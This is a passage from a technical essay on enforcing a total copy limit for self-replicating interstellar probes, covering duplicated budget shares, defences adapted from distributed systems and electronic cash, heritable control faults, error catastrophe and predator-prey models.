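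When an agent disappears, the system raises the version number of that agent's budget and has the gateway refuse new requests under the old number. This barrier, called a fence, doesn't cancel requests that the gateway accepted earlier, so the system must also settle or forfeit each of those and settle every unfinished transfer of budget. It may reissue the provably unused part of the budget only after that. Zhu and Wang prove that the system can't guarantee that this part is unused if it relies on a time limit, an expired lease or a failure detector instead. However long the system waits, a request that never arrived may look the same as one whose reply is late.

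The proof requires that ledgers never lose or corrupt a completed entry and that nobody can forge budgets or receipts. Every payment must pass through the gateway, which must enforce the maximum cost and report results accurately. The system doesn't tolerate Byzantine failures of the ledgers or the gateway, and it doesn't guarantee that tied-up budget will ever become available.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with fixed sequences of events rather than AI models. A program checked all 16,592 states that a small version with two units and two agents could reach, and found no violation. When they changed the rules to allow refunds after a time limit, the program quickly found a sequence that broke the guarantee. They also built a prototype with real databases and ran it through 10 scenarios, killing its processes nine times at critical moments. An independent checker found no violations in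 the prototype, and it caught the faulty refund rule when they added it. The small model included transfers of budget between separate ledgers, the step most like a parent giving a share to its offspring, but the prototype did not.

Probes could adopt the accounting but not the gateway. An agent needs the gateway to make a payment, whereas a probe with its own mine and factory can build a copy without anyone's cooperation. The makers could put a gateway inside each probe, but the issuer would lose contact with both at once and couldn't use the gateway to find out what had happened. A silent probe's share would therefore have to stay in quarantine unless the holder later returned the unused part.

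Another probe could sometimes recover the share by travelling to the wreck, reading the remaining budget from the wreck's memory, and making sure that the wreck could never work again. If the budget consisted of physical cells, like those in Ellery's design, the probe could take the unused cells, and the issuer wouldn't need to reissue anything. But if an offspring disappears between stars, nobody is likely to find the wreck, so its share has to remain unused.

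## What happens when a budget share is duplicated?

A duplicated share can push the total above N. Suppose A, the first probe in the family of eight, gives 4 of its 8 units to B and later gives the same 4 to another probe, X. A, B and X then hold 4 units each, so the family can grow to 12. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that no probe uses a share twice. Crashes, repeated messages and restored backups can make a probe use a share twice by accident, and a probe can also do so on purpose.

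### Crashes during a handover

A crash can duplicate a share if the parent credits the offspring before debiting itself. If the parent debits itself first, the same crash loses the share instead.

File systems rely on a similar rule. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a method called soft updates, which orders disk writes so that the only errors a crash can cause are free blocks wrongly marked as in use. The disk loses some space, but two files never share a block. Renaming a file requires the opposite order, with the new name written before the old one is removed, so that a crash midway leaves the file with an extra name, which is harmless, instead of losing the file. A budget share is different because having two owners is worse than having none.

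A probe that debits first can lose more than one share. *Memoir*, a paper by Parno, Lorch and colleagues on protecting a program's saved data, describes how this can happen. In one design, a program raises a counter that can never go down, then saves its data with the counter's new value. If the computer crashes between these steps, the counter is ahead of every saved file, so the program treats all its files as out of date and never runs again. A probe with this design that crashed at the same point would lose its whole budget.

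Memoir avoids the problem by saving each request before carrying it out and keeping a short summary of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program may repeat the interrupted request but can't replace it with a different one. A probe could likewise recover the share from an interrupted handover by repeating the handover to the same offspring, as long as the offspring counted the share only once.

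### Radio transfers sent twice

The basic budget scheme needs no messages, but the makers might let probes send unused budget by radio. In the earlier example, this could recover the 479 units stranded in an isolated group of stars. The holder subtracts 479 from its budget and sends the units to a probe 10 light-years away. After 25 years without a reply, it sends them again. If the first message arrived and only the reply was lost, the receiver adds 479 units twice. Subtracting the units before sending them doesn't prevent this, because the sender doesn't subtract them again when it resends the message.

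Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why better radios wouldn't solve this. A communication system can filter out duplicates it creates, but a request that the sender deliberately repeats looks like a new message. Only the program that acts on the request can recognize the repeat. In SWALLOW, a data storage system they discuss, every storage request names the object and its version, so the receiving computer can easily recognize a duplicate.

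Probes could number their transfers in the same way. The receiver would keep a permanent list of the numbers it had credited and ignore repeats, so the sender could safely resend a message. Each transfer would also have to name its recipient, since a radio beam may reach several probes. The receiver should record the number before it adds the units, so that a crash between the two steps would lose the transfer rather than allow a repeated message to be credited twice. If the sender gave up and offered the units to a different probe, it would face the problem of reissuing a silent holder's share.

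### Backups that restore spent budget

Over thousands of years, radiation will damage a probe's memory, so the probe needs backups. Suppose probe A saves a backup while it holds 8 units and then gives 4 to B. When its memory fails, A restores the backup and has 8 units again. If A restored the backup after every copy, it could give away 4 units any number of times, and the total would have no limit.

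Parno and colleagues call the deliberate version of this a rollback attack. A checksum, which Wiley suggested as a defence against mutation, would not detect the problem because the old data are genuine and undamaged. Debiting first doesn't help either, because restoring the backup erases the debit.

The conflict arises because an old copy of a probe's instructions is as good as a new one, but an old copy of its budget may be too high. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict in cloud computing. Earlier protection systems treated every return to old data as an attack, so administrators could not restore a working version after a faulty update. The paper's system, REBOUND, allows a return if it complies with a set policy, and records each one in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A probe's policy could allow it to restore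 its instructions but never its budget.

The probe would still need to repair a damaged budget memory. It could store the current budget in several places and lower every copy before each handover. After a fault, it would use the lowest value it could read. This is safe as long as at least one readable copy is up to date, because the probe ignores outdated copies, which are too high. If radiation lowers one of the values, the probe loses some budget.

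*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) studies a related method for groups of computers. A computer that has reverted to old data recovers the current data from the others, without a special counter, provided that such failures don't happen too often. Several computers inside one probe could do this almost instantly. If they all failed together, the probe could follow the requirement in *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens) that a protected program either recover its last stored state or stop. A probe that couldn't recover its budget would set it to 1 and never replicate again.

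### How much random duplication adds

Even with these precautions, some handovers might go wrong. Suppose that whenever a probe halves a budget of s, there is a probability ε that both parent and offspring end up with the full s. Each error is independent, and the offspring's own replication control works normally. Let E(s) be the expected cumulative total from a budget of s, assuming that no share is lost. With probability 1 − ε, the split produces two holders of s/2, and with probability ε it produces two holders of s. Therefore

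E(s) = 2(1 − ε)E(s/2) + 2εE(s).

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives

E(s) = 2E(s/2) × (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

A holder of 1 never replicates, so E(1) = 1. For N = 2^37, the budget reaches 1 after 37 correct halvings, which gives

E(N) = N × ((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε))^37.

The table shows the result for several error rates (own arithmetic).

| Chance that a split duplicates the budget (ε) | Expected total ÷ N |
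|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.46 |
| 5% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 25% | 3.3 million |
| 50% or more | no finite average |

At 50 percent, the average becomes infinite because each split of a budget s produces, on average, one new holder of the full s to replace the old one. Full-budget holders tend to die out below 50 percent and to multiply above it, in which case the copying may never end.

Each of the 37 halvings multiplies the expected total by the same factor, whatever the size of the budget. At low error rates, each adds about εN probes to the average, or about 137 million for ε = 0.1%. The first split has a 0.1% chance of adding 137 billion probes. When the budgets have fallen to 2, about 69 million of the 69 billion splits go wrong, each adding two probes. Both stages add the same number on average, but an error at the first split is rare, while some errors at the later stage are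 practically certain. Protecting only the first few splits would prevent the worst outcomes but barely reduce the average.

The total can rise well above its average of 1.04N. At ε = 0.1%, the first split has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, which would bring the total to at least 2N. The chance that the next split by each of the two holders also goes wrong, so that all three fail, is one in a billion, and the total would then reach at least 4N. Longer runs of errors are even less likely, but because they are possible, the total has no hard upper bound.

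The total is exactly N only if all N − 1 splits are correct. For a 50% chance that they all are, ε would have to be about 5 in a trillion (own arithmetic).

Losses can offset duplication only on average. With ε = 1%, the expected number of working probes returns to N if about 2% of offspring fail before they build anything (own arithmetic). But if the first split duplicates the budget and few offspring fail afterward, the total still ends up far above N.

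### Tokens that a probe can't use twice

The defences in the table either prevent a second use of a share or only reveal it later.

| Defence | Prevents a second use? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| One physical token per unit | Yes | The probe can't make tokens |
| A counter that can't go backwards | Yes, after a restored backup | The probe can't alter or replace the counter |
| Quantum tokens | Yes | An independent checker and long-lived quantum memory |
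| Tokens valid at only one agreed place | Yes | A trusted checker at every place |
| Electronic coins that identify a double spender | No, reveals it later | Records of both uses reach one place |
| Serial numbers for all units | No, reveals it later | Records of both uses reach one place |

A physical token can be in only one place, so neither a crash nor a backup can duplicate it. Ellery's removable memory cells could serve as tokens if the parent moved them to its offspring. But a self-replicating probe's factory can make memory cells, and in Ellery's design it builds the offspring's tail, so a faulty or dishonest probe could make extra cells. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) points out that banknotes are safe from copying because people think exact copies are infeasible to make. The makers would need a token that their probes couldn't manufacture, and the first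 probe would have to carry all N tokens.

A one-way counter protects a budget stored as data against replacement with an older version. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes this method for small connected devices. The program saves the counter's value with its data and, when it restarts, compares the saved value with the counter. If they don't match, the data are old. The paper treats cloning as a separate threat. It would also be a separate threat for probes, because two machines with the same data and counter value would both pass the check.

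*CRISP* (2024) finds the counters in some Intel processors and in standard security chips too slow or short-lived, and prefers one built into a type of flash memory. According to Parno and colleagues, the protected memory in a security chip can withstand about 100,000 writes, so writing to it every second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. But a probe that wrote to it once every 500 years would take 50 million years to reach that limit (own arithmetic), though the chip would also have to keep its contents that long.

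A probe that replaces its own worn-out computer would also have to move the counter's value. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system for moving programs between machines. The new machine's counter starts at zero, so the system adds the old value to it, and ends the program if that value doesn't load correctly. A probe would also have to disable the old computer before starting the new one, or both could use the same budget.

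Counters are better at preventing accidental duplication than deliberate copying. Parno and colleagues assume that an attacker can't physically read the protected hardware. But a probe has the tools to take its own hardware apart, and it builds its offspring's counters.

The physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed quantum money, in which each token contains a quantum state that only the bank can describe. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. Kent (2018) argues in *S-money* that this is especially useful over long distances. When messages are fast, a bank can prevent copying by checking every payment with all its branches, but when the branches are far apart, only quantum tokens prevent double spending without a delay.

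Probes would need a secure way to check the token, which is difficult because the checker has to know which state to expect, and anyone with a full description of the state can prepare another. If the description is stored in the probe's factory, a noncompliant probe could use it to make more tokens. The makers would have to protect the checker from the probe that carries it, and the quantum memory would have to last for thousands of years.

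### Kent's tokens for distant places

S-money, Kent's own proposal, uses ordinary data instead of quantum states. A bank and a customer both have agents at many places. If a token were just a secret number, the customer's agents could present it at two distant places at once, and the bank's agent at each place wouldn't know it had also been presented at the other. The bank's agents could check with one another before accepting it, but that can take about twice as long as a signal needs to cross the network, or 200,000 years for the galaxy. Kent mentions future interstellar markets as a case where such delays would be unacceptable.

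The simplest solution makes each token follow a single path. Before the customer moves a token, she tells the bank's agent where it will be valid next. That agent notifies the agent there, who accepts the token only after receiving this notice. The customer can still copy the number, but agents anywhere else will reject the copy.

S-money also allows tokens without a fixed path. In one of Kent's examples, the customer's agents all over a sphere each report the local price at an agreed time. Once signals have had time to reach every site, the token becomes valid only where the price was highest. All the bank's agents have the same list of prices, so only one of them will accept the token. If two sites tie for the highest price, the token isn't valid anywhere, which is a loss like the one caused by debiting first.

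Probes could use the same rule to send a permission where it is most useful, without anyone choosing the recipient in advance. Suppose all the probes in a region 100 light-years across report how many free stars they can reach. A hundred years later, every probe has all the reports, and the one that can reach the most free stars may use the permission.

The rules can also let a token split. Kent's example is a token worth 10 credits at a single site, up to 7 credits in total at three sites on one continent, or up to 3 credits each on five continents. Probe makers would have to count such a token as 15 units, the largest total it allows (own arithmetic).

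However, S-money needs one of the bank's agents at every place where someone might spend a token. At a newly reached star, the only possible agent is one that the probe brought. If the makers could trust this agent to reject invalid tokens, they could also trust it to keep an ordinary budget. S-money is therefore more useful for moving budget around a settled region, where several independent checkers may exist, than for controlling the front.

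### Exposing a double spender afterwards

Chaum and colleagues designed electronic coins that a shop can accept without contacting the bank. A customer can copy a coin and spend it twice, but the second payment will almost certainly reveal who she is.

Each coin contains pairs of numbers. Either number in a pair looks random on its own, but together they reveal the customer's account number. When she pays, the shop randomly picks one number from each pair for her to reveal. A single payment doesn't identify her. If she spends the coin again, the second shop will probably pick the other number in at least one pair, and the bank can identify her from both shops' records. With 20 pairs, the chance that both shops make identical choices is about one in a million (own arithmetic). After identifying her, the bank can send all shops a blacklist that covers her other coins, if it issued them in a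 linked form.

A budget share could contain similar pairs, with each new probe acting as a shop. But exposure comes after the extra copy exists, and it works mainly as a deterrent. Kent notes that a customer who wants to sabotage the financial system may not care about being caught. The threat of exposure would not stop a probe with a faulty memory either.

Most of this design protects the privacy of honest customers, which probes may not need. A serial number on every unit of budget can reveal duplicates more simply.

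### Overlapping serial numbers

The first probe could start with the serial numbers 0 to 7 instead of a budget of 8. It must stop replicating once it has only one number left. When it builds B, it keeps 0–3 and gives B 4–7. The table shows what happens if it then restores an old backup and builds another probe, X.

| Event | A holds | B holds | X holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0–7 | – | – |
| A builds B | 0–3 | 4–7 | – |
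| A restores its backup | 0–7 | 4–7 | – |
| A builds X | 0–3 | 4–7 | 4–7 |

With plain budgets, B and X would each report 4 units, and the excess would show only when someone added A's 4 and got 12. In a family of billions, an auditor might need almost every record to notice it. With serial numbers, the records of B and X are enough to reveal the duplication, because both list 4–7.

The overlap can disappear as the probes keep dividing their ranges. If B gives away 6–7 and keeps 4–5, while X gives 6–7 to an offspring Y, the current ranges of B and Y don't overlap. Each probe should therefore also carry the original ranges of all its ancestors. B's record would then show that it started with 4–7, and Y's would show that its parent X did too. With halving and N = 2^37, no probe has more than 37 ancestors, and storing their ranges takes less than a kilobyte (own arithmetic).

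*Interval Tree Clocks*, by Almeida, Baquero and Fonte, uses almost the same splitting rule to record which computers know about which changes to shared data, in networks where computers come and go. The first computer owns the whole interval from 0 to 1. When it creates another, it splits the interval and gives the new computer part of it, without asking any other computer. Each computer marks its changes only in its own part, and the method works because no two parts overlap. Almeida and colleagues note a resemblance to credit schemes, which detect when a computation spread over many machines has finished.

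The intervals don't limit the number of computers, because any interval can be halved again. A range of whole numbers can't be split once it contains only one number, so applying the same rule to whole numbers limits the number of copies.

Interval tree clocks also let two computers merge their parts when one of them retires. Probes could return unused numbers this way, but their ranges would break into scattered pieces that take more memory to describe. In simulations with 128 computers that kept splitting and merging, the average record stayed below 2,900 bytes, including the history of changes.

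### How many copies appear before detection

The number of extra copies depends on where the two records are compared. Suppose every parent announces each launch by radio, including the serial numbers it gave away, and a probe 10 light-years from A keeps a list. If A launches X with the same numbers as B, that probe finds the overlap 10 years later and sends X a warning. Even if X is flying directly away at 0.1c, the warning reaches it about 22 years after launch, when X is only 2.2 light-years from A (own arithmetic). If X obeys, it never builds anything, and the excess is one probe.

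Without launch announcements, the duplication may go undetected until B and X hear from each other. Suppose each has a share of about a million units (2^20), and both announce their ranges when they start building at distant stars. Their families double every 500 years. If the stars are 1,000 light-years apart, X's family has grown to 4 probes when B's announcement arrives. At 5,000 light-years, it has grown to 1,024. At 10,000 light-years, it has used the entire share, unless a shortage of nearby stars has slowed its growth. With the slow front from the earlier estimate (β = 0.017), it would have about 8,000 probes by then (own arithmetic).

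These figures assume that X's whole family stops as soon as X hears from B. In practice, the order to stop still has to reach X's descendants. The probes also need a rule for deciding which family may continue, such as choosing the one with the earlier launch date. If they can't tell which launched first, both families have to stop, and the rest of the share is lost.

A probe that duplicates its share on purpose can leave out the announcement or invent a false range. Digital signatures could stop it from inventing ranges that its ancestors never owned, but it could still sign the same range over to two offspring and send them in opposite directions. If neither offspring sends out its record, both can use their full shares before any other probe finds the overlap.

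## What happens when a probe stops obeying its budget and its offspring inherit the fault?

As earlier examples showed, a wrong number in a probe's budget adds only a limited number of copies as long as the replication rule still works. A fault in the rule can add far more. Suppose the control in B, from the family of eight, stops reading the budget, so B builds whenever it has material and gives each offspring a share of 2. If the offspring's controls work, the uncontrolled building ends when B breaks down. At one copy every 500 years, B could build 2,000 offspring in a million years, and they and their descendants would add at most 4,000 probes. But if B copies the damaged control into its offspring, they also build whenever they have material. Their family could double every 500 years and reach 137 billion after 18,500 years, given enough room and material, and no budget would stop it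 (own arithmetic). The earlier proof no longer applies because it assumes that a holder of 1 doesn't replicate. Damage to the replication control that a probe passes on to its offspring is called a heritable fault.

### How rare the fault must be

Let p be the chance that a single replication produces a heritable fault that disables the budget. The chance of at least one such fault in R replications is

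1 − (1 − p)^R,

which is close to Rp when Rp is small. Using up a budget of 2^37 takes about 137 billion replications. To keep the chance of any such fault below one in a million, p must therefore be below 10^-6 divided by 1.37 × 10^11, or about 7 × 10^-18. The table shows the risk at other rates (own arithmetic, assuming independent faults).

| Chance of a fault per replication (p) | Chance of at least one fault in 2^37 replications |
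|---|---|
| 10^-9 | practically certain |
| 10^-11 | 75% |
| 10^-12 | 13% |
| 10^-15 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 10^-17 | 1 in 730,000 |

A smaller copy limit makes the target easier to reach. With N = 1 million, a rate of 10^-12 is enough.

The makers couldn't confirm a fault rate of 7 × 10^-18 per replication by testing. To be 95 percent confident of it, they would need to observe about 4 × 10^17 replications without a fault, three million times as many as the mission requires (own arithmetic). They would instead have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts, and the result would depend on how the parts fail together.

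### Three checks and inherited damage

Suppose each probe has three separate checks, any of which can block a copy the budget doesn't allow, and each check breaks once in a million replications. If the budget fails only when all three break in the same replication, the chance is 10^-18 per replication. Over 2^37 replications, the risk is about 1.4 × 10^-7, or one in 7 million.

This calculation assumes that a probe with one broken check doesn't pass the damage on to its descendants. If it does, they start with only two working checks. They still obey their budgets, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the damage, and a later replication can break another check.

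Assume that a check that breaks during a replication stays broken in both parent and offspring, and that no probe repairs it. After k rounds, every probe's line of descent has been through k replications. The chance that a given check has broken somewhere along that line is about k × 10^-6, and the chance that all three have is about k³ × 10^-18. The chance that the last one breaks in round k is therefore about (k³ − (k − 1)³) × 10^-18. Round k has 2^(k−1) replications, so the expected number of replications in which a probe loses its last check is

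10^-18 × Σ 2^(k−1) × (k³ − (k − 1)³), summed from k = 1 to 37.

This comes to about 5 × 10^-4, so the risk is on the order of 10^-3, nearly 4,000 times as high as before. If only the offspring inherited the damage, the risk would be about 1 in 7,000 (own arithmetic).

Inspection between replications removes most of this extra risk. If each probe tests its checks before copying itself and repairs half of the broken ones, the risk falls to about one in a million. If it repairs 99 percent of them, the risk is almost as low as it would be with no inherited damage (own arithmetic, assuming the inspection misses each broken check independently).

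A probe that finds a broken check could also stop replicating for good, instead of attempting a repair that might go wrong. If each of three checks breaks once in a million replications, stopping both parent and offspring every time would reduce the final total by only about 0.01 percent (own arithmetic). However, the probes also inherit the inspection system, so damage can accumulate again if that system breaks and nothing tests it.

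### When the checks share a weakness

Multiplying the three failure rates is valid only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If one in a million check failures had a cause that disabled all three checks at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the combined failure rate would be 10^-12 per replication and the risk would be 13 percent (own arithmetic). A design error is worse because every probe has it from the start. Three identical checks with the same programming error would all approve the same forbidden copy.

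Makers can reduce this danger by using several kinds of defence. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose a layered system for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Error-correcting codes would repair damaged instructions, and fixed neural networks would prevent the machines from learning new behaviour. The machines would also need sodium and chlorine from Earth, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply at the lunar south pole. An operator could stop replication by cutting off either supply.

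Another layer of the design removes transmitters so that the machines can't combine their computing power. This would suit a budget scheme but make a counting scheme impossible.

No operator could cut off supplies to probes that use local ore around distant stars, but a part the probes can't build could serve as the physical token described earlier. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, explains that an early NASA study expected a replicating factory to make about 90 to 96 percent of its own components and to get the rest from home as "vitamins". These would be the hardest components to make, such as semiconductors and precision bearings. Marinko regards this dependence as an obstacle to self-replication, but it would also enforce a copy limit. If every probe needs one such part to work, even a family with a damaged budget control must stop replicating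 when its supply of parts runs out.

If each part weighed one gram, the first probe's supply of N parts would weigh one tonne for N = 1 million and 137,000 tonnes for N = 2^37 (own arithmetic). The limit would hold despite any heritable fault, as long as no probe could make the part, reuse one from a dead probe or work without it.

### Wiley's comparison with cancer

In his reply to Sagan and Newman, Wiley argues that heritable faults would be rare enough without such measures. To support his idea that a checksum could stop mutants, he points out that computer memory constantly loses its charge and must restore every bit thousands of times per second, yet almost no errors go uncorrected. He also compares filling the galaxy, which takes about 10^11 replications, with a human lifetime, in which the body's cells divide about 10^16 times. He concludes that even without better engineering, the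 risk of a runaway should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

The checksum argument is strong for damaged instructions. A random change has a 2^-64 chance of passing a 64-digit binary checksum. Even if all 137 billion replications produced damaged instructions, the chance that any would pass is less than one in 100 million (own arithmetic). A contributor to the online discussion *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* similarly argues that a little extra error-correcting code could prevent copying errors until the end of the universe.

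But a checksum tests only the instructions. If the part that compares the two numbers always reports a match, it will accept any instructions. A fault can also pass from machine to machine while the instructions remain perfect. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning about "physical mutation", in which a badly built robot arm builds new arms with the same error. Today's computers don't build their own successors, so their low error rates are little evidence that probes would avoid this kind of fault.

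The numerical comparison with cancer is weaker. If, for illustration, 40 percent of people develop cancer during their lives, a hundred-thousandth of that risk is 4 in a million, which is above the target of one in a million. The 40 percent risk corresponds to about 4 × 10^-17 cancers per cell division (own arithmetic), so the rate that probes need is not far from one that living bodies achieve.

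The comparison doesn't imply that probes would do as well. Building a probe means making and assembling an entire factory, which can go wrong in different ways from cell division. Cancer also generally requires several faults in the same line of cells, so the number of divisions along each line matters as well as the total, as with the three checks. A body also detects and kills many damaged cells, while a faulty probe may be light-years from any machine that could stop it.

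Wiley answers the last point by arguing that advanced probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would recognize dangerous offspring. This helps if the parent is sound, but a parent that already has the fault may not recognize it as dangerous in its offspring.

### How tumours get past the telomere counter

Ellery's generation counter is modeled on telomeres, which eventually become too short for a cell to keep dividing. The enzyme telomerase can lengthen them again. According to *Telomeres and aging*, most of the body's cells switch telomerase off around the time of birth, but stem cells and the cells that produce eggs and sperm still need it. In laboratory cultures, activating TERT, the gene for the enzyme's main working part, was enough to let ordinary connective-tissue cells divide indefinitely.

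*Deciphering the Functions of Telomerase Reverse Transcriptase in Head and Neck Cancer* reports that 80 to 90 percent of cancers reactivate telomerase. A change to a single letter of DNA can contribute to this. *Telomere Length Changes in Cancer* identifies two such changes as the most common mutations in the TERT promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how active the gene is. Tornesello, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reactivation of telomerase reverse transcriptase expression in cancer* that promoter mutations can create new places for activating proteins to attach.

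Tumours can also activate TERT by making extra copies of the gene, moving it next to a different control region, or changing the chemical marks on its promoter. Reviews differ on which route is most common. *Telomeres, telomerase, and cancer* ranks changes in chemical marks first, at 53 percent, whereas *A Review of Telomere Attrition in Cancer and Aging* reports promoter mutations in most telomerase-positive cancers.

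The 10 to 15 percent of cancers without active telomerase maintain their telomeres by a separate process called alternative lengthening, which copies telomere DNA from an existing stretch. Some tumours seem to use both methods. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length and Their Role in Human Disease* describes a study of 11,123 samples from 33 types of cancer, in which 31 to 40 percent of cancers showed medium or high activity in both. Blocking one method may therefore not restore the limit on cell division.

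These percentages come from cells that are already cancerous, so they show how the counter fails but not how often it fails per division. They still point to the weakness noted earlier in Ellery's design, where a faulty probe could make extra memory cells. A living cell likewise carries genes for refilling its counter, because some cells need to refill theirs.

A low count also doesn't prove that the limit works. In another study described in the same review, 70 percent of tumours had shorter telomeres than normal tissue, even though tumour cells keep dividing. Similarly, a runaway probe could keep reporting a budget of 2 after every copy it builds.

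*The Role of Telomerase in Cellular Stress Response* notes that active TERT alone doesn't make a cell malignant, because a cell has other restraints on growth. Probes would have other restraints only if their makers added them. Without them, a probe designed to replicate whenever it is allowed to would have nothing to stop it once its budget fails.

### Could errors end replication first?

Errors could also have the opposite effect and make the probes unable to replicate. Kowald (2016) makes this argument in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* by comparing probes to ribosomes, the cell structures that build proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation builds a worse one until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Kowald argues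 that a probe's machine tools face the same problem, even if their software never changes.

He illustrates it with a simple model. The probes' quality after n generations is S(n) = q^n, where q is less than 1. The time to build a copy is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d),

where S_d is the quality at which replication fails and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes a loss of 5 percent per generation (q = 0.95), failure at 10 percent quality (S_d = 0.1) and an initial building time of 500 years, which gives k = 425. His probes fly at 0.01c between stars 5 light-years apart. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. Replication fails after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

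At the local density of stars, a sphere of that radius holds about 190,000 stars (own arithmetic). With one probe per star, decay would therefore limit the total without any budget. But the model limits only the number of generations, so early probes could keep making copies for as long as they lasted. It also gives every probe in a generation the same quality. If some offspring were better than others, they would leave more descendants, and the decline could slow or stop.

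Decay could even make a runaway more likely. In Kowald's model, a probe in the 20th generation has 36 percent of the original quality but can still replicate. If the budget control wears out at a similar rate, it might fail before the factory does. The makers would have to design the factory so that it can't run without a working budget control.

Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the error catastrophe. He doubts that anyone would build such a probe, because high accuracy slows replication and the makers would want results within their own lifetimes. But makers who plan for a galaxy-wide copy limit are presumably more patient.

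Ellery answers Kowald with error-correcting codes, limits on the number of generations, and precise measurement and calibration of the machinery. Only calibration addresses Kowald's mechanism directly, because the other two don't correct worn tools. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, examines claims that probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the initial industrial base and the motives of both makers and machines, and concludes that probes may spread across the galaxy if initial conditions are favourable. Ellery cites him for the condition that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

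Marinko suspects that radiation damage, brittle metal and slowly changing solder joints would stop replication early. Practical experience can't settle whether he is right. He notes that engineers have almost no data on machines more than about 50 years old, while a probe may need to last thousands of years. If he is right, a copy limit is unnecessary, but makers who relied on decay would have nothing to stop replication if it continued.

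### Probes that prey on other probes

Mutants might also destroy other probes for their materials. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could stop the spread of self-replicating probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations of predators and prey. He simulated 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, with probes travelling between neighbouring stars. In his basic case, the populations at one star, without travel, follow

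dR/dt = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

dP/dt = RP − P,

where R and P are the numbers of prey and predators in thousands, and time is in millions of years. The 20 means that a star's resources can support at most 20,000 prey.

In this case, the populations rise and fall over about 9 million years, with smaller swings each time, and then settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star (own arithmetic, setting both rates of change to zero). Predation reduces the prey to 5 percent of what the star could support but doesn't eliminate them. When Forgan varied growth rates, resources or travel between the stars, the populations sometimes kept fluctuating, but many prey survived. In his model, the stars don't move, they have unlimited raw material, and predators can't eat one another.

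Even steady populations would break a limit on total copies, because new probes keep replacing those that die. At the population levels above, predators and prey together build about 1,000 probes per star every million years. Across 500 stars, I calculate that this comes to about 500 million probes over a billion years, ignoring travel between stars.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka–Volterra models for extraterrestrial self-replicating probes*, find instead that the mutants drive the original probes to extinction and spread through the galaxy in their place. Predation then reduces the total number of probes even less than in Forgan's model. They also advise against programming a probe to stop replicating when it has mutated too much to recognize the originals as its own kind. For a copy limit, programming it to stop is safer, since a mutant that stops replicating can't add to the total.

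### Could obedient probes contain a runaway family?

Makers could deliberately build predator probes to hunt a runaway family, but Wiley's analysis of accidental predators shows why this is difficult. Probes can't easily attack one another between stars, so predators have to catch their prey when it stops. If the predators also stop to replicate, they advance no faster than the prey and never reach the probes moving away from them on the far side of the family's expansion.

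Hunters can catch up with a runaway family if they fly straight to its front without replicating. Suppose the family spreads 10 light-years every 600 years, and the hunters leave its home star at 0.1c after some delay. The table shows how far the family has spread when the hunters reach its front, assuming that its population doubles every 600 years until there is one probe per star (own arithmetic).

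| Delay before the hunters leave | Distance at which they reach the front | Runaway probes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 20 light-years | 4 |
| 5,000 years | 100 light-years | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 years | 200 light-years | about 130,000 |

The hunters must find every runaway probe, because a single survivor can start the growth again. Forgan's predators never find them all. The hunters also count towards N, and obedient probes that have reached a budget of 1 can't build hunters. The makers would have to keep part of the budget in reserve in every region, since they can't predict where a fault will arise.

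A family of probes that stops obeying its budget deep inside the settled region is easier to contain than one at the edge. A radio warning reaches a probe 100 light-years away in 100 years, while the runaway probes take 6,000 years to get there. If the warned probe has budget left, it has time to build defenders. At the edge, the runaway probes can leave for stars where there are no probes to warn.

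Obedient probes might also block runaway probes by occupying the surrounding stars. Wiley discusses a model by Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony either expands or stays put. If too few expand, the colonies that stay put eventually enclose them and growth stops. When Wiley lets colonies die in his simulations, the trapped colonies escape through the gaps. A ring of obedient probes would have the same weakness, and it would work only if the runaway probes still followed the rule of one probe per star.

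A heritable fault in hunters' targeting could make them attack obedient probes. Hunters also can't restore a limit that has already been exceeded, because destroying a probe doesn't lower the cumulative total of copies made.

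## Can budgets be combined with slow counting?

Budgets can be combined with slow counting if the budgets limit copying and the counts are used only for checking. Each probe builds only from its own budget, so it doesn't need an up-to-date count to make a copy. Messages move unused budget to places with free stars and carry reports that let other probes check the accounts. These reports can be thousands of years old without risking a breach of the limit.

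One probe in each region can hold a reserve and hand out budgets from it, so that few long-distance messages are needed. The region's limit is the total of the budgets handed out plus what is left in the reserve, and the regional limits add up to at most N.

### Moving budget between two regions

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives rules for such transfers between databases. In one example, two air bases must keep at least 100 aircraft in total, and each has 80. If each must keep at least 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other.

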